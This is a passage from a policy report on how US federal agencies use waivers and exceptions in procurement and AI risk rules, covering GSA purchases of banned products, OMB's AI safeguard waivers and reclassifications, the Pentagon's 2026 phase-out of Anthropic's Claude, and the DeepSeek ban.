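The staff's research included a table comparing cameras against GSA's requirements, but they completed it only for the camera they wanted. They also wrote that the cameras did not transmit or store data, although the cameras had Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and some storage. They later told the auditors that users preferred this model because it could sit in the middle of a table, which GSA had never listed as a requirement.

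GSA's chief information officer signed a memorandum agreeing to the purchase and acknowledging that the cameras "run afoul of the spirit" of President Biden's Buy American order. He told auditors that he had not read the research and had trusted his team. In October 2022 GSA bought 80 more cameras in the same way, although staff knew auditors were examining the first purchase. By then three suitable cameras complied with the trade rules.

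Security researchers had meanwhile found that attackers could use the cameras to get into the owner's network. The manufacturer issued updates, but GSA did not allow the cameras to connect to its network, so someone had to update each one by hand. In September 2023, 29 of the 210 active cameras registered to GSA email addresses still lacked the fixes. The 210 include cameras that GSA had bought outside the pilot.

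GSA agreed to stop buying such cameras when compliant ones would meet its needs, but resisted returning those it had. At a House hearing in February 2024, it defended the purchase, partly by arguing that the trade rules depend on a purchase's value. Robert Erickson, the deputy inspector general, said the agency's argument "does not pass the commonsense test", MeriTalk reported. He also said the auditors had found no evidence that staff had deliberately provided misleading information.

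Even if the errors were honest, the contracting officer relied on the people who wanted the cameras to tell her whether she had to buy them. She told the auditors that with accurate research she would have had to consider only compliant cameras. An officer buying an AI model would probably rely even more on technical staff, who may already prefer one model and are often the only people in the agency who can compare it with a tested alternative.

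#### Banned products in the government's catalogue

The second case involves products that Congress had banned. GSA runs long-term contracts through which other agencies order millions of commercial products. The agency searched its online shop for banned technology nine times between November 2018 and February 2022, and found 32 prohibited items on 23 contracts. They included computer monitors and antivirus software, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (2023).

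Hiding an item in the online shop left it on the seller's price list, from which agencies could still order. One reseller offered 21 types of banned antivirus software. GSA changed the reseller's contract three times in 2020 and 2021 to remove them, but they stayed on the reseller's price list until March 2023. The software was presumably from Kaspersky, whose products Congress had banned without allowing waivers.

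Sellers also put 10 of the 32 items back in the online shop under slightly different part numbers, which GSA's search did not catch. It is unclear whether they did this deliberately. A GSA official later said only two of the ten still contained banned software. A rule that listed untested AI models by name could have the same problem, since developers release new versions every few months.

GSA was also slow to apply the whole ban. Section 889 covers the five Chinese companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, and GSA knew of more than 400 of these. But GSA did not start looking for their products until February 2022, two and a half years after the ban on buying them took effect. One subsidiary sold about $87,000 of goods through the catalogue in fiscal year 2020.

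Federal agencies bought about $7 billion of telecommunications products through the catalogue during the period, but nobody knows how much of that went on banned items. GSA knew of at least one agency that had bought some, but it did not track such purchases or warn the buyers. The auditors found banned items on the price lists of 4 of the 34 contracts they examined. They had deliberately chosen contracts that looked suspicious, so this 12% rate is a poor estimate for the catalogue as a whole.

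GSA accepted all the recommendations, cancelled one contract, and approved corrected price lists for three others. In *Made in China* (Erickson, 2024), the inspector general's office told Congress that GSA had an acceptable plan but still had to complete it.

### Do strict waivers push officials towards quieter routes?

Officials who can't get a waiver may look for another way to buy what they want, and the alternatives may leave less of a record. For example, an agency might relabel a use of AI or choose a different type of contract without signing anything like a waiver. Tight waiver terms could then reduce the number of waivers while making the rule's real coverage harder to measure.

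There is little direct evidence for this, and the closest comes from Mansfield. A federal training institute had published a table of innovative ways to buy. None of the techniques required a deviation from the FAR, though the table mentioned other transaction agreements, which fall outside it. Mansfield concluded that avoiding the FAR is "presumably" easier than deviating from it. This is a reasonable guess from an experienced practitioner, but agencies may choose these agreements for other reasons, such as attracting companies that dislike government paperwork. The table also covers only purchasing methods, so the conclusion may not apply to safety or security rules.

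The camera purchases fit the theory only in part. They were lawful only if a senior official found that no compliant camera was available, and an accurate finding would have stopped them. The contracting officer instead let them go ahead on her own decision. But her account suggests that she was misinformed, and there is no sign that she bypassed the senior official to avoid a refusal.

The banned antivirus software is even weaker evidence. It stayed on sale even though the Kaspersky ban has no waiver, but the auditors traced the problem to sellers' false declarations and GSA's poor checks. They did not report that any official had quietly bought Kaspersky software because a waiver was impossible.

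The two broadest changes were also made publicly. OMB published its reasons for withdrawing the software attestation, and Blum and colleagues asked agencies to send in their overhaul deviations for public posting. In both cases the administration objected to the rules themselves, and the software policy already allowed waivers. Political leaders can openly remove a rule they dislike, so the less visible routes seem more useful to staff who want a particular product and have no power to change the rule.

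A good way to test the theory would be to track what agencies buy after officials refuse their waiver requests. If they usually bought a compliant product, that would count strongly against the theory, whereas often buying the original product under another label or type of contract would support it. Another test would be to compare breaches before and after a waiver provision became stricter. GAO's 2018 audit of Buy American errors predates central review of waivers, but its sample was too small for this comparison. Larger random samples of purchases from before and after central review began would show whether errors had become more common.

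Either test would require auditors to examine what agencies bought, including purchases made without a waiver request. The inspector general investigated the cameras only because a GSA employee complained.

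## How have agencies used waivers of federal AI risk requirements?

Agencies have reported almost no waivers of the federal government's AI risk requirements. At the first deadline, in December 2024, OMB gave them extra time for most of the AI uses covered. At the second, in April 2026, some agencies complied, while others relabelled uses as less risky or missed the deadline without a waiver.

### Rules for agencies, not suppliers

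The current requirements are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21. They apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about someone's benefits, job or medical treatment.

Before using such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

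Once the AI is in use, the agency must monitor it for harm, train its operators and keep it under suitable human oversight. People affected by its decisions must be able to get a human review and appeal "when appropriate", and users must be able to give feedback. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the AI.

OMB specifies that M-25-21 "governs only agencies' own use of AI", so it doesn't bind the companies that sell AI. An agency that can't examine a commercial model directly can test it by sending it queries, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. Contract terms for suppliers come from separate documents, such as OMB's memorandum M-26-04. An AI safety condition would make the supplier responsible for testing, so the agencies' record under M-25-21 is only indirect evidence of how officials would treat such a condition.

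### The waiver test is older than M-25-21

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular AI application. The officer must assess the risks of the specific system in its context, and find in writing that compliance would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground makes this a mission-need waiver. A veterans' hospital, for example, could probably argue both grounds if compliance meant switching off a tool that detects sepsis until someone finished an independent review.

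The officer can't delegate the decision. Each waiver must be recertified every year, and the officer must report it to OMB within 30 days, with the supporting evidence. The agency must also publish a summary.

Under President Biden, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, already had the current waiver test in the same words, including the phrase about an unacceptable impediment. It also had the annual recertification, the 30-day report and the ban on delegation. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the current test a "broader, more permissive standard" than the one under Biden, but the two texts do not support that.

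Langevin's argument is better supported when it concerns the rules surrounding the waiver. OMB publishes a list of purposes, such as screening job applicants, for which it presumes AI is risky enough to need the safeguards. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a use on the list did not need the safeguards. The officer had to document a risk assessment and inform OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, any "appropriate agency official" can make that decision and send the paperwork to the chief AI officer, who must show it to OMB on request.

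M-25-21 also introduced an exemption for pilots and dropped the requirements to notify people harmed by an AI decision and to let people opt out of AI decisions. Agencies with fewer requirements and easier exemptions have less need for waivers.

| | Waiver | Pilot exemption | Finding that a listed use is not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer | An appropriate agency official |
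| Main condition | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The pilot is limited in scale and duration | The AI does not meet the definition of high-impact |
| Notice to OMB | Within 30 days | None specified | On request |
| Public summary | Yes | None specified | Yes |

The chief AI officer also has a conflict of interest. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". M-24-10 had already asked them to promote AI, but the administration now puts more weight on that role. An officer whose main task is to spread AI through the agency may readily see a safeguard that isn't yet in place as an obstacle to the agency's work.

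### Extra time in 2024

M-24-10 required agencies to have the safeguards in place by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI. If an agency couldn't meet the deadline for a particular use, it could ask OMB for a non-renewable extension of up to a year. It had to explain the delay, describe how it would limit the risks in the meantime and submit a plan for complying.

By 16 December, agencies had reported 227 uses that affected people's rights or safety, and 206 of these (91%) had received extensions, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Some agencies had not yet reported, and the final count in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* was 351 such uses, so at least 59% of them received extensions.

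Most of these uses had some safeguards. By the same date, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. A use needed an extension if it lacked even one required practice, and many of the 206 uses probably lacked only a few.

OMB considered whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical government work when it decided on extensions. This is similar to the mission-need ground for a waiver, so an agency that could get an extension may not have needed a waiver. The CIO Council gave no total for waivers, although OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had required agencies to post a summary of each waiver by 1 December.

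The ban on renewals mattered less than it seemed to, because OMB replaced the old memorandum before the longest extensions would have run out on 1 December 2025. The new memorandum, M-25-21, was issued in April 2025 and gave agencies until 3 April 2026, so the uses that still counted as high-impact got another four months without a renewal.

### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (autumn 2025) examined about 20 agency compliance plans. Most described a process for granting waivers, but no agency reported having approved one. Four agencies, including Labor and Veterans Affairs, had found no uses that needed a waiver. The National Archives would grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

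After the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The results varied widely, according to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, filled in the risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other high-impact uses or returned them to an earlier stage, so they no longer had to comply. The rule requires agencies to stop using AI that falls short, so if staff really have stopped using the four tools, the requirement worked, even though the change could look like a way around it.

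The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system. The new labels may well be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the Department of Energy did not respond to FedScoop's questions, and relabelling systems around a deadline raises suspicion.

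Other agencies had neither complied fully nor reported a waiver. EPA's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still under development and that nobody had completed an independent review. For uses already in operation, M-25-21 required agencies to either waive any unmet requirements or switch the AI off.

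The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventories and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security runs Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and check their identities against a biometric database. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, although agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

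FedScoop described the Department of Energy as "one of the only agencies" with a waiver in use. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. This is the best-documented waiver of a federal AI safeguard, but it was apparently unnecessary, because the department had labelled the tool as not high-impact and the review requirement therefore did not apply to it.

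No further waivers seem to have become public since then, but new ones would be slow to appear in the public data. OMB last updated its government-wide inventory on 14 April, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). In August, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* published a tally rebuilt from OMB's file, but the tally has no separate category for waivers.

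OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required agencies to publish a summary of each active waiver by 3 April 2026. If an agency keeps some AI uses secret, it must still publish how many of them have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

### What counts as a "principal basis"?

Agencies have reported far more reclassifications than waivers. For 2025, they reported 3,611 AI uses and labelled 445 (12%) as high-impact. They examined another 110 that were presumed high-impact and concluded that they were not, so they decided that the safeguards did not apply to about one in five of the 555 uses in the two groups combined.

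The table covers the four agencies with the most high-impact uses in 2025, plus Health and Human Services, which reported the most AI uses overall. The 2024 figures come from OMB and the 2025 figures from AI Analytics.

| Agency | Rights- or safety-impacting uses, 2024 | High-impact uses, 2025 | All reported uses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 | 215 | 367 |
| Justice | 124 | 114 | 314 |
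| Homeland Security | 34 | 55 | 238 |
| Energy | 3 | 29 | 340 |
| Health and Human Services | 4 | 2 | 447 |
| Whole inventory | 351 | 445 | 3,611 |

The number of covered uses rose, but their share of the inventory fell from about 16% to 12%, partly because of how agencies report. NASA, for example, listed 425 uses, up from 18, largely because it began including research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

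A better test is to follow the same uses from one year to the next, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) did for those it could match by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 (85%) were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses, including some that help FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. Eight other uses gained the label. Agencies clearly did not relabel everything, but the comparison omits about 140 of the 351 covered uses from 2024.

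In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argued that the test makes little technical sense. High-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides, and it can be hard to tell how much the decision depends on the AI's output. Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

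That test would be clearer but far broader. It could require an impact assessment for a tool that only summarises a case file, and agencies with few AI specialists might have less time for the systems that effectively make decisions.

M-24-10 had already directed agencies to consider whether an AI's output was a principal basis for a decision, although Brookings treats "principal basis" as a Trump administration change from a test of whether AI would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The more important change is in the list of presumed uses. In M-25-21, the presumption covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency must answer that disputed question before the presumption applies. The presumption therefore does little to restrain an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards.

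#### OPM's advice on hiring

In August 2026, OPM interpreted "principal basis" narrowly in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which advises agencies on AI that screens résumés, a use that OMB presumes is high-impact. OPM says the AI is typically not a principal basis for the decision if an official reviews the application, decides independently and justifies the decision from the original documents. It takes a similar view of AI that scores and ranks candidates if an official reviews and certifies the results.

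OPM advised agencies that human review does not automatically exempt a use from high-impact treatment. If officials approve the AI's recommendations without checking the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. OPM consulted OMB, but OPM's advice is not an official OMB ruling, and each agency remains responsible for its own decision. For uses that stay high-impact, OPM reminded agencies that they could adopt the safeguards or request a waiver, and pointed them to sample wording for a waiver justification.

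The advice is reasonable for an official who has an afternoon to read ten applications. An official with a thousand may check only the candidates the AI recommends and never read the rest, even though a human officially makes every decision. To learn whether the review was genuine, an auditor would need to examine how long officials spent on each file and how often they disagreed with the AI.

Staff shortages make genuine review less likely. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that an Agriculture Department IT official had concluded that cuts made human oversight of AI untenable. If an agency loses the reviewers who kept its AI from being a principal basis for decisions, the use would become high-impact again under OPM's reasoning. But the agency would have to notice the change and relabel the use, and it would have fewer people to carry out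 the safeguards.

Some agencies may also have misclassified uses without trying to avoid the requirements. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small companies, identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, although OMB's list of such uses includes AI that helps decide who gets federal loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses.

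### The pilot exemption

An agency can also run high-impact AI as a pilot without following the minimum practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it and keep a central record. People who interact with the AI should be able to opt out "when possible", and the agency should still apply those practices "where practicable".

OMB did not define "limited". An agency could test a fraud detector on benefit claims in one state for six months, and claimants might not be able to opt out, because an optional fraud check would catch few frauds. A wrongly flagged claimant would suffer the same harm as under a permanent programme. Yet the test would not require the chief AI officer to find that the safeguards were dangerous or unworkable, whereas a waiver would.

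Agencies need pilots to try AI in realistic conditions before they can judge it. M-24-10 encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, with strong monitoring, but did not give them a general exemption. It exempted AI only when agencies used it solely to evaluate a possible purchase or to carry out the required testing.

The 2025 inventory lists 440 pilots, most of which are probably not high-impact. There is no direct evidence that agencies have prolonged pilots to avoid the safeguards. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot around the April deadline, as an agency should if it decides not to deploy the AI. But OMB requires agencies to provide details on safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so the inventory contains little information about how agencies protect people during pilots.

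### Why are there so few waivers?

The most favourable explanation is that agencies complied. Veterans Affairs and Labor reported that they had, and agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. Many of the requirements are also qualified by phrases such as "where feasible", so an agency can often comply by doing less, without a waiver.

The public data cannot confirm this. AI Analytics found that, for any given safeguard, agencies had given no answer for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. They reported an established appeal process for only 16. But those figures include pilots and uses still in development, for which agencies did not have to answer, and a blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing.

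Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. That figure probably either leaves out the April update from Veterans Affairs or counts the department's unfinished safeguards as missing. The department's 90 uses are 20% of all high-impact uses, so if Brookings had counted them as complete, its figure could not have exceeded 80%.

Some of the missing information may reflect weaker reporting rather than weaker safeguards. Friedler noted that Veterans Affairs had published more in 2024 about how it protected veterans. The department may still take the same precautions, but outsiders can no longer check. Poor reporting could also hide waivers. M-25-21 requires agencies that have no waivers to say so publicly, yet most inventories do not mention waivers.

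Reclassification explains part of the gap, because a use that an agency rules out never needs a waiver. The 32 downgraded uses and the 110 presumed uses, which probably overlap, far outnumber the known waivers. The decisions may still be right, but an outsider can't judge whether officials avoided a safeguard or corrected a label without knowing how they use each system.

The EPA and NASA cases suggest a simpler reason, which is that agencies seem to have faced few consequences for missing the deadline. Neither agency had finished the required work or reported a waiver, and there is no public sign that OMB made them switch off any AI systems. A chief AI officer has little reason to sign a waiver, defend it to OMB and publish it if the agency can keep using its AI without one.

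If OMB began enforcing the shutdown rule, waivers would probably increase. That could be an improvement, because each waiver would identify a missing safeguard and an official who had accepted responsibility for it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach, and could show how risk management "is really going".

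The inventory also leaves out the agencies with the strongest claims of mission need. The Pentagon does not have to list its individual AI uses, and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices. M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. Other policies, including a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, govern that AI, and departures from them would not appear in the waiver reports that M-25-21 requires.

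## What did the Pentagon's removal of Claude show about mission-critical exemptions?

In 2026 the Pentagon took just over seven months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, even though its forces relied on Claude in the war with Iran. The removal order allowed exemptions for mission-critical work, but no exemption granted under it has become public. Most users probably didn't need one, because the deadline moved and other suppliers could replace Claude. The White House reportedly let Anthropic keep supplying its models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which had no substitute ready.

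### Why the Pentagon banned Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

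In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. A senior official told CBS News that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses.

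On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that used it had six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. The law defines this as a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March.

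Hegseth also announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Contractors could then use Claude for all their civilian customers without applying for a waiver.

The courts disagreed about the ban. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation made under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation made under another law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Seventeen former officials urged the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop.

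### Who could get an exemption

In a memorandum dated 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and gave contractors the same deadline to stop using them on defence work. Davies alone could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Each applicant also needed a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk.

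These exemptions would be mission-need waivers with stricter terms than those in M-25-21. A commander had to show Davies, who was not running the operation, that no alternative would work. But the terms that CBS News and Reuters reported include no time limit on exemptions and no requirement to disclose them to Congress or the public.

Much also depends on what "viable" means. Suppose a rival model takes three hours to summarise a night's intelligence reports and Claude takes one. A commander might call the rival useless because the information arrives too late to act on. Davies could reply that analysts used to take several days to do the same work by hand. Both would be right about the facts, and the memorandum as reported doesn't specify how much worse an alternative can be before it stops being viable.

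The memorandum also told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. The users of those systems would have had the best claim to an exemption, but they had to comply first. That order makes much more sense if the Pentagon believed that Claude was dangerous than if officials regarded the rule as a formality.

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" because he thought most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, including any open-source code that came from the company (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). The Pentagon has not published a count of requests, so it is impossible to tell whether many arrived and Davies rejected them.

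### A deadline that moved

Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. On 2 April Davies signed a second memorandum, almost identical to the first, that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. It left out the earlier description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The later deadline gave every user more time, which made individual exemptions less urgent.

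Passing the order down took part of the time. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, although some had heard earlier. Breaking Defense pointed out that even finding every use could be difficult, because software companies build on each other's products and a user may not know that an application relies on Claude.

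Other contractors moved much faster. Within days of the ban, ten defence companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Most of J2's companies read the requirements strictly. They had large defence contracts to lose and no reason yet to expect leniency.

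Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, supplied most of the public information on progress. In August he said that the department had deleted "over 90%" of the software (Harici, *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*). On 10 September he told reporters that the move on classified systems was about 90% complete and would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The two figures may cover different systems. If they cover the same ones, the department made little progress between the two statements.

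It is also unclear what Michael was counting. If he was counting applications, a tool for drafting emails would count as much as a tool for finding targets, and the hardest systems to change would tend to be among the last to move. The 90% is good evidence that most of the work had moved, but it doesn't show that the military's dependence on Claude had fallen by 90%.

Accounts of the final weeks differ. Michael said in September that all the work on Maven, the military's AI-enabled intelligence and targeting system, had moved "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October to help analyse intelligence, including for operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese news site's account of the BBC report (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Both could be right if the remaining work ran on systems other than Maven.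 Michael had an interest in making the move look complete, and the BBC's sources were anonymous.

By 12 October a Pentagon official had confirmed that the department no longer used Anthropic's products. If the BBC's sources were right, some users missed the 29 September deadline by at least a few days, and no public exemption covers them. A delay of a few days is minor in a project of this size, but the late users would have carried on without a waiver, as EPA and NASA did after the April deadline for AI safeguards.

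### The NSA keeps its access

The clearest departure from the ban happened outside the exemption process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said that in April the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The New York Times later reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the agency.

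The reason was that intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run the current models from OpenAI and other companies, while Mythos also ran on older chips. According to *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, The Decoder's summary of the Times report, this supposedly made Mythos the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks.

These facts fit the test in Davies's memorandum quite well, because the work was important to national security and the NSA had no alternative it could run. But the reported approval came from the White House, and there is no public sign that Davies granted an exemption or that the NSA submitted a risk plan. A count of exemptions under the memorandum would still be zero, even though one of the government's most sensitive agencies was using the banned company's strongest model. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon's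 October announcement included the NSA.

Less than two months after the ban began, civilian agencies also wanted Mythos for its cybersecurity capabilities, which created new demand for exceptions to the ban. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that OMB told agencies that asked that it was looking into the matter, and that the White House was discussing terms with Anthropic. NASA had begun deploying the model around the same time, according to news reports that the California court cited.

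These dealings also hurt the government in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the talks about Mythos as evidence that officials did not truly fear sabotage by Anthropic. A signed exemption could have had the same effect, so officials defending the ban had a reason not to put one in writing. Nothing shows that this influenced Davies. An AI testing requirement would be less prone to this problem, because waiving a test for one urgent purchase does not contradict an accusation against the supplier.

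### Other suppliers made exemptions less necessary

When the ban began, Claude was the only AI model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, so nearly every classified user could have argued that there was no viable alternative. If the Pentagon had ordered Claude's removal within a week, Davies would have had to grant exemptions widely or cut off tools that the military was using in a war. The phase-out gave the department time to put alternatives in place.

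Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models into classified military systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But the deal did not immediately give the Pentagon a working replacement for Claude on its classified networks. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, who ran the Pentagon's digital and AI office, expected to need over a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Cloud providers and the Pentagon had tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and the replacements presumably needed similar checks.

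By September, Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He was in charge of replacing Claude, so his praise is weak evidence of the new models' quality, but it suggests that nobody at the top of the department would have accepted a claim that Claude was irreplaceable.

Some staff were less satisfied with the government's AI tools. One official, speaking anonymously, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. A rival model may therefore be as capable as Claude but a poor substitute until someone connects it to the systems people work in. Similarly, according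 to 吳, a former defence official told the BBC that removing Claude would be "painful" because such tools are not "plug-and-play".

Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. It would also be a mistake under a safety condition, because an agency with only one supplier has to choose between a waiver and doing without while the model is tested. An agency with three suppliers can buy from another one in the meantime.

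However, a ban on one company makes alternatives unusually easy to find, because every other company complies automatically. The Pentagon could even accept a rival with some limits. According to Scientific American, OpenAI added restrictions on surveillance to its deal after criticism. Under a testing requirement, agencies could switch to a rival only if its model had been tested. If no leading developer had finished testing when the rule took effect, agencies would be in the NSA's position, with several models on the market and none they could lawfully use.

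### A ban that its enforcers wanted

The Pentagon banned Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, so the ban is a poor proxy for a rule meant to make AI safer. In one respect, the ban was harder to satisfy than a safety condition would be. A developer that faces a testing requirement can submit its model and keep its contract, but Anthropic could apparently get the ban lifted only by giving up limits it considered essential. Suppliers should need fewer waivers when they have an acceptable way to comply.

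Politics, however, gave commanders reasons not to seek exemptions. Hegseth had called the decision "final", and Trump had described Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company". A commander who wanted to keep that company's product would have had to apply to the official who had signed the removal order. Some commanders may have decided that finding another model was better for their careers. The administration was not completely united, but *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in early September after comments by Howard Lutnick, another senior official.

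An AI safety condition could not count on that kind of support. Leaders who want to field a new model quickly may see its tests as a delay, and the official who decides on waivers will probably hear more from frustrated users than from anyone worried about the tests. That official could then grant many more exemptions under the same wording, "no viable alternative". The absence of public exemptions in the Claude case is therefore better evidence of how determined the leadership was than of how well Davies drafted the terms.

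The case is better evidence about dependence. The military replaced a model during a war, after building it into its intelligence systems. Changing software is easier than taking magnets out of finished fighters, and a fixed transition period was enough for most users, as it was under Section 889. An agency may be right that a model is indispensable now but still be able to replace it within eight months, so a temporary waiver would often be enough. The expense of the change and any delays or mistakes it caused are not public, but they would determine how willing the Pentagon is to do it again.

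## What waivers and exceptions do current AI contract rules allow?

Current AI rules in federal contracts rely more on exceptions than on waivers. The Secretary of Defense can waive a ban on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for almost any military purpose. OMB's rule on politically neutral AI has no waiver provision, but it does not cover national security systems or free open-source models. None of the main rules makes sales depend on a frontier safety test, which checks whether an advanced model could cause severe harm, so agencies have not yet had such a condition to waive.

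### The ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, signed in December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered" AI from the department's systems and devices. The ban covers anything developed by DeepSeek, by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, or by companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has a stake of at least 20%. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

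Contractors may not use covered AI to perform a Pentagon contract, but they may use it elsewhere in their business. A consultancy could use DeepSeek to draft advertisements for a shoe company and still advise the Army, as long as it kept the model out of its Army work. Under Part B of Section 889, a company can lose a contract for using Huawei equipment anywhere in its business. Because the AI ban is narrower, it should need far fewer waivers.

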